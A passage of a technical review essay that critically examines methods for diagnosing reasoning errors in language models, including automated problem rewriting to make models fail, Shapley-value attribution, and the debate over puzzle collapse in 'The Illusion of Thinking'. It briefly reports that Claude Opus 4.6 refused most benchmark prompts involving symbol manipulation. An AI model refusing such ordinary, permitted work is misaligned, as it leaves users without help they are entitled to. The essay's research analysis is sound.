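A second model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, tested ErrorMap's accuracy by choosing between the category ErrorMap had assigned to an error and another drawn at random from the list. Qwen chose the assigned category 92% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. But if ErrorMap had put every error in its second-best category, the random alternative would be the best one in only 1 case out of 16, so a perfect judge would still choose the assigned category 94% of the time. The 92% score therefore shows that the categories are roughly right, but not that ErrorMap can tell a logical error from a computation error. For MMLU-Pro, which has five categories, second-best labels would score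 only 75%, so ErrorMap's 91% there is better evidence of accuracy.

Labels tend to be wrong when two categories are similar. *FormalRx* (2026), a study of errors in translating mathematics into formal language, sorts these errors into 28 categories. People who checked 200 of its labels found 98% correct, and most of the inconsistencies were between neighboring categories.

Qwen also accepted 91% of the judge's explanations of individual errors. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues didn't measure how often it would accept a wrong explanation, but another of their experiments suggests that it could do so fairly often. They ran the first stage with different versions of the prompt and compared 100 pairs of labels by hand. In 75 pairs, the labels were compatible and differed mainly in wording or detail, while in the other 25 they described different errors. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues attribute this to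 the "soft nature" of errors, which can have more than one reasonable description. That may be true of some pairs, but an answer has only one *first* major error, so at least one label is wrong where the two really conflict.

ErrorMap's evaluation lacks an obvious test, which is to have people label a sample of errors without seeing ErrorMap's labels. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026), a study of errors in code written by language models, ran this kind of test on LLM classifiers. Two experts labeled each example independently, and a classifier's prediction counted as correct only if it exactly matched the experts' labels.

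Even if ErrorMap's labels matched the experts', they would not establish why a model failed. The prompt tells the judge to describe the model's thinking ("failed to recognize fact X") rather than the outcome ("selected the wrong answer"), so the judge may name causes that the written answer can't confirm. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge that outputs only partly show what happens inside a model.

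### Fixed and induced lists

ErrorMap derives its categories from the errors, so the categories can change with the sample, the prompt and the model doing the sorting. When Ashury-Tahan and colleagues rebuilt ErrorAtlas from a 15% sample with a reworded prompt, 88% of the original categories had a counterpart in the new list. Some of the matches are generous, such as "naming/symbol error" with "data retrieval or lookup error", and "counting/enumeration error" with "statistical or probability miscalculation". With a smaller model and a 5% sample, only 52% of the original categories had a counterpart. This variation is a good reason to fix the list before comparing models, which users of ErrorAtlas can do by skipping the step that creates categories.

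The alternative is to write the list of failure modes in advance. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu et al., 2026) defines ten, each with an example, and applies them to proofs of 200 problems from middle school to university level. "Hidden assumption", for instance, covers using a theorem without checking its conditions. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read each proof and marked every failure mode it found, using "others" for errors outside the list. Proofs suit this purpose because one bad step makes the whole argument invalid. When asked to prove that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, Gemini itself argued that a straight line is the shortest path between two points. The judge marked this as circular because that fact usually rests on the inequality being proved.

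Guo and colleagues checked the judge's verdicts on 240 proofs and found close agreement, but they compared only whether each proof passed or failed, not which failure modes the judge had marked. They also repeated the analysis with GPT-5 as the judge. These are the average shares of failed proofs with each of the four most common failure modes, across ten target models:

| Failure mode | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | GPT-5 as judge |
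|---|---|---|
| Incomplete proof | 54% | 74% |
| Logic violation | 44% | 48% |
| Vague argument | 32% | 64% |
| Hidden assumption | 28% | 65% |

The same four failure modes are the most common in both distributions, which Guo and colleagues call highly similar, but the rates for two of them roughly double from one to the other. The choice of judge also affects comparisons between models. Guo and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro did well partly because its arguments were less often vague. When Gemini judged its own work, only 5% of its failed proofs contained a vague argument, compared with 66% when GPT-5 was the judge, which is about average for the ten models.

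In one case, the judge applied the most common failure mode, "incomplete proof", to a sound proof of the rule for divisibility by 11 because the proof used standard facts about remainders that the problem hadn't listed. Guo and colleagues count this as a mistake by the judge, which they found was often too strict. The judge's prompt, as printed in the paper, also requires two verdicts on "vague argument" and none on "incomplete proof". This may be a misprint, but if not, it is unclear how the judge reported incomplete proofs.

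Telling models to avoid these failures made little difference. Guo and colleagues asked three models to check each step, avoid vague arguments and prove any advanced theorem they used. The share of correct proofs rose from 21% to 24.5% at best for OpenAI's o4-mini, and from 37% to 37.5% for DeepSeek-R1.

Yin, Sun and colleagues argue in *Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems* that predefined categories can't capture the full range of errors. In the proof study, the judge marked "others" in 13% of failed proofs on average, so the list did miss some. Still, a fixed list with definitions and examples lets a second judge, or a person, apply the same categories to the same proofs. Without such a list, the disagreement between Gemini and GPT-5 would have been much harder to see.

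### Counting successes as well as failures

A list of errors, fixed or induced, does not show how often a model fails at a given kind of reasoning. Suppose 40 of a model's failures involve adding up costs and 10 involve counting combinations. If the model adds up costs in 800 solutions and counts combinations in only 20, its failure rate is 5% for adding up costs and 50% for counting combinations, so counting combinations is the bigger weakness even though it appears in fewer failures. ErrorMap can't calculate these rates because it examines only wrong answers. ProbeLLM also examines some correct answers, the near misses, but uses them to write its descriptions, not to calculate failure rates.

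*Systematic Diagnosis of Brittle Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Parupudi, 2025) analyzes correct solutions as well as incorrect ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model, worked through 1,000 GSM8K problems step by step and got 849 right. Parupudi converted every sentence of every solution into an embedding, grouped similar sentences, and had GPT-4o mini name the groups. A group's correctness rate is the share of its sentences that come from solutions with the right final answer. The rate was 100% for calculating the total cost of items (26 sentences), 27% for substituting and simplifying equations (11 sentences) and 0% for calculating combinations with restrictions (11 sentences). The NeurIPS version of the paper also tests GPT-4o mini, adds two more sets of problems, and reports the same contrast between groups.

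Parupudi concludes from these figures that the model has mastered some kinds of reasoning and fails completely at closely related ones. The evidence for complete failure is weak. The paper elsewhere calls the group with 0% "topping combinations", so its 11 sentences may well come from one or two problems about pizza. The significance test treats these sentences as 11 separate results, but if they all belong to one solution, the 0% reflects a single wrong answer by a model that got 15% of all the problems wrong. With at least 170 groups and a significance threshold of 5%, several groups could also pass by chance.

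Parupudi also counts every sentence of a failed solution as a failure, including the correct ones. If a model adds up the costs correctly and then miscounts the combinations, the success rate for adding up costs falls too. A kind of sentence that tends to appear in solutions to hard problems will therefore look unreliable even if the model never gets it wrong. Parupudi had already used GPT-4o mini to find the first error in each failed solution, and could have got a much better estimate by counting only that step as a failure, the steps before it as successes, and the steps after it as neither.

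## Testing a proposed cause with new or altered problems

A model's low success rate on counting problems suggests that it is weak at counting, but the cause could be something else the problems have in common, such as their length. Researchers can test an explanation in two ways. In a prediction test, they use the explanation to predict which new questions the model will get wrong. In a causal test, they change only the suspected feature of a question and measure whether the error rate changes. An explanation such as "the model fails on long problems" can pass the prediction test but fail the causal test if length only tends to occur alongside the real cause.

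### Generating problems from hypotheses about weak skills

In 2026, researchers used HypoGeniC, a program in which a language model proposes hypotheses from examples, to generate hard mathematics problems. This model receives a batch of problems with the target model's answers, each marked right or wrong. It proposes hypotheses about which skills make the target model fail, such as geometry combined with algebra. It may use only skills from a fixed list, and the prompt forbids it to give reasons for the failures, so the hypotheses predict only where the target model will fail.

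To score a hypothesis, an LLM uses it to classify the target model's answer to another problem as right or wrong. The hypothesis's accuracy is the share of answers classified correctly. An LLM then generates new problems that target the skills in a hypothesis. More accurate hypotheses tended to produce harder problems. On problems from the most accurate ones, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored as low as 45%, compared with 77% on the original MATH benchmark of competition problems.

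This accuracy is a poor measure of whether a hypothesis is true. The scoring LLM sees the target model's answer, so it can check the mathematics and ignore the hypothesis. It could also score well by calling every answer correct, which would give 77% if Llama is right on 77% of the scoring problems, as it is on MATH. Most of the published sample hypotheses score between 70% and 83%. The scores are also noisy, so choosing the hypotheses with the highest accuracy partly selects for chance. Three almost identically worded hypotheses about prealgebra combined with algebra scored 64%, 81% and 83%.

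The new problems may also be harder for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis, since the prompt calls for challenging problems and suggests combining several steps or skills. Some of the problems have nothing to do with the stated skill. The samples for "function evaluation/composition" include questions about bread sales, quiz averages and a company's payroll, but none that asks for the value of a function.

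One of these samples has no solution. A factory has one machine that makes 200 units an hour for $100 and another that makes 300 units an hour for $150. The task is to find how long to run each to make at least 2,800 units for at most $1,200. Both machines cost 50 cents per unit, so 2,800 units cost $1,400. If the test included such problems, they account for some of Llama's drop from 77% to 45%.

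In a fairer test, the same writer would produce equally long problems about skills the model is supposed to be good at, with the same instruction to make them challenging. The link between accuracy and difficulty is some evidence for the hypotheses, but geometry problems may be harder than prealgebra for almost any model. Comparing several target models on the same new problems would show whether the weakness is specific to Llama.

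### Rewriting problems: MaSTer

A system can avoid differences in topic by rewording the same problem. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (Hou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents one such system, MaSTer (Math Stress Tester), which starts from problems that the target model has solved. A rewriter LLM receives a problem and its answer, and tries to reword the problem so that the target model fails while the meaning and the answer stay the same. A second LLM, the verifier, checks whether the meaning has changed and whether the target model's answer is still right.

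If the meaning is unchanged and the answer is wrong, the search stops and MaSTer records a failure. Otherwise the rewriter sees the result and tries again. MaSTer runs five such conversations in parallel with up to three rewrites each, so a problem can go through 15 versions. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was both rewriter and verifier. The target models had these results on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a sample of 500 problems from MATH:

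| Target model | GSM8K accuracy, before → after | Solved problems broken | MATH-500 accuracy, before → after | Solved problems broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 45% → 3% | 94% | 30% → 3% | 89% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63% → 14% | 78% | 27% → 4% | 86% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76% → 28% | 64% | 29% → 6% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 83% → 32% | 62% | 83% → 31% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 92% → 49% | 47% | 82% → 44% | 46% |

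In the "after" figures, a problem counts as failed if the model fails any of up to 15 rewritten versions, so these figures are not ordinary accuracies on rewritten problems. A model that answers each version correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, would fail at least one of 15 versions on 54% of problems (1 − 0.95¹⁵).

To test how much of the effect comes from repeated attempts, Hou and colleagues asked two models the original question as many times as MaSTer had queried them, with some randomness in the answers. On GSM8K, DeepSeek's distilled model failed at least once on 39% of the problems it had solved, compared with 62% under MaSTer. For Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 68% and 94%. Rewriting makes failures more common, but more than half of the failures could have occurred without it. When they ran the rewrites that the models had failed on five more times, the two models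 answered correctly between 41% and 54% of the time. They call these weaknesses reproducible, but they don't report the same retest for the original wording, which would show how much worse the rewrites are.

The number of attempts also affects comparisons with other tests. In the main comparison, MaSTer made Llama-3-8B fail 64% of the problems it had previously solved, compared with 48% for GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems that people helped to create. In a separate experiment with two other models, Hou and colleagues gave each method the same number of attempts. GSM-Plus made one of these models, DeepSeek's distilled model, fail 84% of the problems, compared with 62% for MaSTer. MaSTer's main advantage is that it needs no human work.

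Annotators checked 120 of the recorded failures and confirmed that 117 were real, with the problem's meaning unchanged and the model's answer wrong. This precision may not hold for stronger models, because the verifier checks up to 15 rewrites per problem and could be wrong about any of them. If it wrongly records a failure on 1% of rewrites, a model that never fails will appear to fail on 14% of problems.

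#### What caused the failure?

Even a real failure on a rewritten problem does not show which change caused it. In one example, Marie pays $50 for a chicken meal at $12, five packs of milk at $3 each, four apples at $1.50 each and some pizzas at $8.50 each. The other items cost $33, leaving $17 for two pizzas. The first rewrite reordered the items, and the target model still answered correctly. The second added water and a discount, and the verifier rejected it because the meaning had changed. In the third, Marie picked up three bottles of water at $0.75 each but returned them before paying, and the model incorrectly answered five pizzas.

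The model answered five because it left out the $33 for the other food. It also wrongly included the price of the water, which is the explanation given, but that did not change the answer. The model subtracted only the $2.25 for the water from $50, divided the remaining $47.75 by $8.50, and rounded down to five. If it had ignored the water but still left out the other food, it would have divided $50 by $8.50 and again rounded down to five. The water may still have distracted the model from the other items.

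One rewrite can also lead models to make unrelated errors. In another problem, Kylar buys 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price, for a total of $64. The rewrite adds a $10 vase and asks for the cost of the glasses alone. Only Llama-3-8B's error directly involved the vase. The model correctly reached $64, then added the price of the vase. DeepSeek's distilled model misread a phrase from the original problem, taking each glass to cost 60% of the previous one. Gemma-2-2B left out the discount and answered $80.

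MaSTer's general explanations are no better tested. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct sorted the failures into types, and the four most common, led by a "breakdown in sequential reasoning", cover 80% of cases. According to the analysis of a problem about walking ten dogs, the model did not multiply by ten because the rewrite moved "each dog" to the end of a sentence. This is a good hypothesis, but the rewrite also replaced ".5 hours" with "half an hour" and mentioned the number of days in a week, and either of those changes could be responsible instead. Moving "each dog" back to its original position would be an easy way to test the hypothesis.

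#### Newer models

The target models in the main experiment are small and old by current standards. Another test used a stronger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, with GPT-5 as rewriter and verifier. Qwen3 solved 26 of the original problems, and MaSTer produced altered versions of 6 of them (23%) that the model got wrong. The sample is small, but the result suggests that stronger models are also vulnerable to a targeted search.

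Simple changes to a problem now reduce accuracy less than they used to. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 school problems with changed names or numbers. When the model reasoned in words, its accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points, and 1.8% of the problems went from right to wrong. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 kinds of changes to AIME problems, mostly to the form of the text. The average drop was 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 47% for the open-weight Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped by 52%, but it refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols, so much of this drop is weak evidence about its reasoning.

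Frontier models still have trouble with some changes to a problem. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), typing errors lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4 in its thinking mode by an average of 14.7 points, the largest drop among the frontier models in the study.

### Dividing the blame: TRUE

MaSTer can change several features at once without measuring the effect of each. *TRUE* (Yang, 2026) tries to measure these effects separately. An LLM groups similar problems, compares failed solutions with reference solutions, and describes the failure modes it finds. TRUE then inserts these failure modes into problems the target model solved and removes them from problems it failed, recalculating the reference answer where necessary. It uses Shapley values to divide the change in performance among the failure modes.

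The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players according to what each contributes. Let v(S) be the model's error rate when the set of failure modes S is present, and let K be the total number of failure modes. The Shapley value of failure mode i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the increase in errors when i joins the failure modes already in S. The first bracket is a weight, chosen so that φᵢ is the average increase over all the orders in which the failure modes could be added.

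Suppose the error rate is 10% with neither of two failure modes, 30% with A alone, 20% with B alone and 60% with both. There are two possible orders, so each increase has a weight of one half:

- A: ½(30 − 10) + ½(60 − 20) = 10 + 20 = 30 points
- B: ½(20 − 10) + ½(60 − 30) = 5 + 15 = 20 points

The two Shapley values add up to 50 points, the full increase from 10% to 60%. A alone adds 20 points and B alone adds 10. The other 20 points arise only when both are present, and the Shapley values split them equally between A and B. Removing A lowers the error rate by 40 points when B is present and by 20 when B is absent, so no single edit has the 30-point effect assigned to A. Someone deciding which failure mode to fix would learn more from the four error rates than from the two Shapley values.

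*Shapley Sets* (2023) gives a similar example with the function x₁ + 2x₂x₃. When all three inputs go from an average of 0 to 1, each gets the same Shapley value, although changing x₂ or x₃ from 1 has twice the effect of changing x₁. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that attempts to fix the mathematical problems of such explanations add complexity, including a need for causal reasoning. The Shapley formula only divides up the effects that an experiment has measured, so if the edits also changed something else, the formula will attribute the effect of that change to the failure modes.

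#### TRUE's experiments

Yang tested two groups of problems from each of three benchmarks: MATH, BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and CRUXEval (predicting what short programs do). Each group had five failure modes, which can be combined in 32 ways. The highest values were 0.37 for "area calculation" in prealgebra and 0.32 for "application of formulas" in algebra. The highest value in the logic problems was 0.25, for "overlooking constraints", and in programs with loops or recursion it was 0.27, for "unconditional update". Yang defines v as the rate of correct answers, which would give harmful failure modes negative values, so the positive values presumably measure the loss in accuracy.

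The lists of failure modes were fairly stable when Yang repeated the procedure on samples of problems from a group. Their average overlap, measured as the number of shared failure modes divided by the number of distinct failure modes across both lists, was between 0.59 and 1. Two lists of five that share four have an overlap of 0.67. The rankings were much less stable. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, averaged between 0.33 and 0.44 with samples of 40 problems. If two lists share four failure modes, a score of 0.33 means that two of the six pairs are in the opposite order. Larger samples did not reliably improve agreement, which in algebra was 0.71 with 10 problems and 0.44 with 40. The ranking, which is based on the Shapley values, is therefore the least reliable part of the result.

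TRUE also tests individual solutions. A verifier, built from an LLM and tools such as a calculator, tries to reach the answer from a solution's steps without seeing the original problem. It succeeded for about 95% of correct solutions on MATH but 39% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several sources. The test measures whether the written steps are complete, but a model could write complete steps without having used them to find its answer.

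In a third experiment, Yang altered single problems and used the solutions to predict success on similar ones. The predictions were much better than those based on the original problem alone. However, Yang's claim that success rates on altered problems closely match those on test problems is too strong. In economics and finance, the success rate was 100% on altered problems and 40% on test problems.

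### Does an edit change only one feature?

Some of TRUE's failure modes are hard to insert without changing other things. Adding the topic "area calculation" to a problem also adds a step, more numbers and more text. "Overlooking constraints" describes the model's behavior, so an editor can only add a constraint that the model might overlook. If the model then fails, the cause could be the new constraint or just the longer problem. Yang reports no check that the edits changed only the intended feature.

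Language models often change more of a text than they should when editing it. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), annotators judged 90% of LLM-made edits successful at undermining a paper's argument, but only 79% minimal. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, reports an edit aimed at one misleading word pattern that removed four. That edit can test whether the four patterns together affect the classifier, but not whether the intended one does.

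In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) corrected for some of these side effects. They studied reward models, which score the responses of language models, and used GPT-4o to change one feature of a response, such as whether its tone was positive. GPT-4o nearly always fixed typos too, so comparing the original with the rewrite mixed the effects of the two changes. They therefore had GPT-4o rewrite its own version to restore the original tone, and compared the two rewrites. GPT-4o had fixed the typos in both, so the effect of fixing them canceled out.

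TRUE could do the same by inserting a failure mode, removing it again and comparing the two edited versions. This correction works only if the side effects of editing are the same in both directions and add to the main effect without interacting with it. The second condition is doubtful for reasoning problems, where extra text may do more harm if there is also an extra constraint to remember.

Exact edits avoid much of the difficulty. In its mathematics tests, *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) replaces or deletes one sentence of a problem and leaves the rest unchanged. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses fixed rules to replace names or turn "$5" into "5 dollars" in GSM8K problems. These methods work only for features that a simple rule can change, such as the cook's name in the egg problem. A rule can't easily remove that problem's successive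 fractions.

Even a perfect edit can appear to have an effect it doesn't have, because TRUE inserts failure modes only into solved problems and removes them only from failed ones. Suppose the target model answers any version of any problem correctly 80% of the time, with or without a supposed failure mode. Out of 100 problems, it solves 80. It then solves 64 of those 80 after the failure mode is inserted, and 16 of the 20 failed problems after the failure mode is removed. If the original results also count, the model has 64 right answers out of 100 with the failure mode (64 + 0) and 96 without it (80 + 16), an apparent drop of 32 points from a feature that has no effect. Yang doesn't specify whether the original results count in this way. Rerunning the original problems along with the edited ones would remove this bias.

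### Using both tests

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system that comes closer to a clean causal test. It collects 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, most of them taken from real conversations, and an LLM looks for unexpected behavior in the responses. An agent then proposes causes, edits the prompt to test them, and collects 30 new responses after each edit. A separate LLM answers the same yes-or-no question about every response, so the rate of "yes" answers can be compared before and after an edit.

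In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b` and changed nothing else, the error occurred in 1 of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. The explanation that Gemma relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic passes both tests because changing the names changes the error rate and the explanation correctly predicts the effect of other names. Identifying the computation inside the network that links the names to the error would still require intervening on the network itself.

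Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of CHIVE's explanations are probably partly wrong or incomplete, so they use only the measured results of the edits as evidence. An LLM judge flagged about 10% of the edits for changing more than one thing, and about another 10% of the results were not reproduced when an agent made the described edit again. CHIVE also investigates only behavior that occurs in at least 30% of responses to a prompt, which excludes less frequent errors that may make up many of a strong model's mistakes.

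Plausible causes are easy to propose. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which researchers had used an interpretability tool to find the cause of a model's behavior. Karvonen's team described only the behavior to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. For each case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Testing such guesses costs only about $1 to $2 per investigation in fees for the LLM that runs it, excluding the cost of running the target model.

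Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their own behavior, using CHIVE's explanations as examples. They then asked other LLMs to predict the effects of edits using the trained models' explanations. These explanations helped weak LLMs but misled strong ones, because they often contained specific, confident, but false claims about an edit's effect.

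## Puzzle simulators and the dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Some puzzles can be made larger without changing their rules, whereas it is hard to change only one feature of a word problem. A program can also check a puzzle solution move by move, so correct solutions aren't marked as failures because of a wrong reference answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) used four such puzzles to find the size at which reasoning models begin to fail, and concluded that the models' reasoning collapses beyond a certain complexity. Critics replied that the test had caused many of the failures.

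### The puzzles and the collapse

In the Tower of Hanoi, disks are stacked by size on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding forward into the single empty space or jumping over one checker of the other color. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top block of a stack.

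| Puzzle | Size n | Fewest moves | Size at which accuracy neared zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | disks | 2ⁿ − 1 | 8 or 9 (255 or 511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | checkers of each color | (n + 1)² − 1 | about 4 (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | actor–agent pairs | 11 for three pairs | about 3 |
| Blocks World | blocks | roughly proportional to n | about 30 |

A simulator keeps track of the position and stops at the first illegal move. *BeyondBench* (2025) prints an attempt at the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi by Qwen3-4B, a small model. Move 23 would put disk 5 on top of disk 3, which is smaller. The output continues past this illegal move and presents the puzzle as solved at move 63, although seven disks need at least 127 moves. Simulators can also have faults. The one for Checker Jumping in Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large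 Language Models*, tests only whether the jumped space is occupied, so it would accept an illegal jump over a checker of the same color.

Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length. They also tested o3-mini and a smaller DeepSeek model. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and most could write up to 64,000 tokens. Extended reasoning helped little or not at all on the smallest puzzles and clearly helped on medium ones, but accuracy on the largest fell to about zero with or without it.

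The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the point of collapse, even though they had tokens to spare. The drop was largest for o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit.

"The Illusion of Thinking" also put a solution algorithm in the prompt for two of the puzzles, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. For the Tower of Hanoi, this suggests that the models have trouble carrying out the method rather than finding it. The Checker Jumping result is weaker evidence because the algorithm in that prompt is a trial-and-error search that doesn't specify which move to make.

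### Which failures came from the test?

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat for three, yet the models scored zero for not solving these puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues have since limited the puzzle to five pairs. They note that their models already failed with three pairs, which is solvable. The objection is therefore correct but doesn't explain those failures.

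Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle. The model had little trouble with a two-person boat, which is enough for at most three pairs, so not all reasoning models share the early failures. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, but reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs and a four-person boat. The 100-pair puzzle takes almost no planning, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, in 197 crossings.

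The main objection to the Tower of Hanoi results concerned the length of the answer. Lawsen estimated that each move takes about 10 tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks (about 41,000 tokens) but not 13 (about 82,000). Shojaee and colleagues accordingly dropped the towers with more than 12 disks. As Lawsen acknowledges, the limit can't explain the collapse at eight or nine disks, but he argues that the models stopped early to keep their answers short, and quotes one response that broke off "to avoid making this too long".

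Shojaee and colleagues answer that the first failure with eight disks typically came around move 50 of 255, long before length became a problem. This is good evidence if most of those failures were illegal moves, but the paper doesn't report how many were illegal moves and how many were lists that ended early.

Two replications also suggest that the output limit was not the main cause. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models had 30,000 tokens for the Tower of Hanoi and never ran out. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, continuing from the position it had reached, and it still failed at around eight disks. Splitting up the answer shortens each response, but the model still has to get all 255 moves of the eight-disk puzzle right.

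Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy in a few trials. The models evidently knew the algorithm, which is a standard programming exercise. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to test whether models can carry out the steps themselves. The two results are compatible, and both indicate that the problem is in carrying out the steps. Lawsen did not ask for programs that solve the other three puzzles.

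He objected that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder than finding any solution at all, although the simulator accepted both. The prompt in the revised Apple paper asks only for a solution.

### Giving up or going wrong

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, tried to measure how often models give up on the Tower of Hanoi because the answer seems too long, which they call context anxiety. LLM judges looked for remarks to that effect in the models' reasoning:

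| Target model | 7 disks | 8 disks | 10 disks | 12 disks | Failures attributed to giving up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74% | 41% | 8% | 0% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 29% | 5% | 0% | 66% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 66% | 34% | 7% | 0% | 42% |
| o4-mini | 83% | 61% | 22% | 4% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 55% | 16% | 2% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% | 22% | 3% | 0% | 5% |

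All of these models are far behind today's frontier, so their accuracies are only of historical interest. The last column supports Lawsen for the two models that Shojaee and colleagues studied most closely. But accuracy fell just as steeply for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which rarely gave up, so giving up can't be the general explanation.

The percentages are rough because, compared with human labels, the judges wrongly flagged 21% of the reasoning without such remarks and missed 20% of the cases with them. Some of the accuracies, such as 2%, are also impossible with the stated 30 problems per size.

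Models were sometimes right to give up, because the full answer would have exceeded their token limit. Igbinedion and colleagues say that every answer fitted within the limits, but they also estimate that a Claude model needs about 25 tokens per move in their answer format. At that rate, a twelve-disk solution would take about 102,000 tokens, well over the limit of 64,000. These puzzles account for about a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures.

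Igbinedion and colleagues also trained a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, on successful reasoning that contained no remarks about length. On puzzles with seven disks, the rate of such remarks fell from 63% to 34%, but accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, or from one of 30 puzzles to two. Most of this model's difficulty evidently had other causes.

### How small errors add up

Even a model that never gives up and always reasons in the same way will show a steep fall in accuracy. Suppose it gets each move right with probability 0.999, independently of the others. The probability of getting all L moves right is 0.999ᴸ:

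| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% |

Accuracy falls steeply because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so the steep fall does not by itself show a change in how the model reasons. An error rate of 0.15% per move would give accuracies of 83%, 68% and 22% for 7, 8 and 10 disks, close to the 83%, 61% and 22% that Igbinedion and colleagues report for o4-mini.

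Utsho and colleagues overlook this when they interpret their results. They tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and four other models on nine puzzles, and found that accuracy often fell by more than 50% beyond a certain puzzle size. They argue that real algorithmic reasoning would get worse gradually, so an abrupt fall suggests pattern matching. But they also use the formula pᴸ for the Tower of Hanoi and note that it produces a sharp collapse. They define the point of collapse as the size where accuracy falls fastest, so any declining curve has one.

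A constant error rate doesn't fit all the data, however. In the Apple study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but with eight disks it typically failed around move 50. An error rate of 2% per move would put the average first error at move 50, but it would also cause errors in almost half of the five-disk solutions.

### A formula for accumulated errors

*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) proposes an explanation for why errors become more likely as a task gets longer. Each step of a repetitive task depends on only a few earlier tokens, but the model's attention heads also pick up a little information from the many irrelevant ones. This introduces small errors, which tend to add up instead of canceling out because these tokens are so similar. When the total error exceeds a threshold, the model writes a wrong token.

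Let c be the length of the task, such as the number of moves. Raju and Netrapalli treat the largest error in a run as a vector with q components. Each component follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation proportional to c. The answer is correct if the vector's length stays below the threshold, so the accuracy is

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2).

Here γ(s, y) is the integral of tˢ⁻¹e⁻ᵗ from 0 to y, and Γ(s) is the same integral from 0 to infinity. The parameter q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. The parameter r measures the noise. The ratio of the average squared error to the squared threshold is rc², which equals 1 when c = 1/√r. For q = 2, the formula simplifies to a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

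To test the formula on the Tower of Hanoi, they kept the number of disks at 10 and asked for only the first c moves. They shuffled the disk labels to rule out memorized answers and included a rule for finding each move. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best fit was q = 3.0 and r = 0.000075, which makes 1/√r about 115 moves. The equivalent lengths for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 are 62 and 34 moves. With Gemini 2.5 Pro's values, the formula behaves very differently from a constant error rate:

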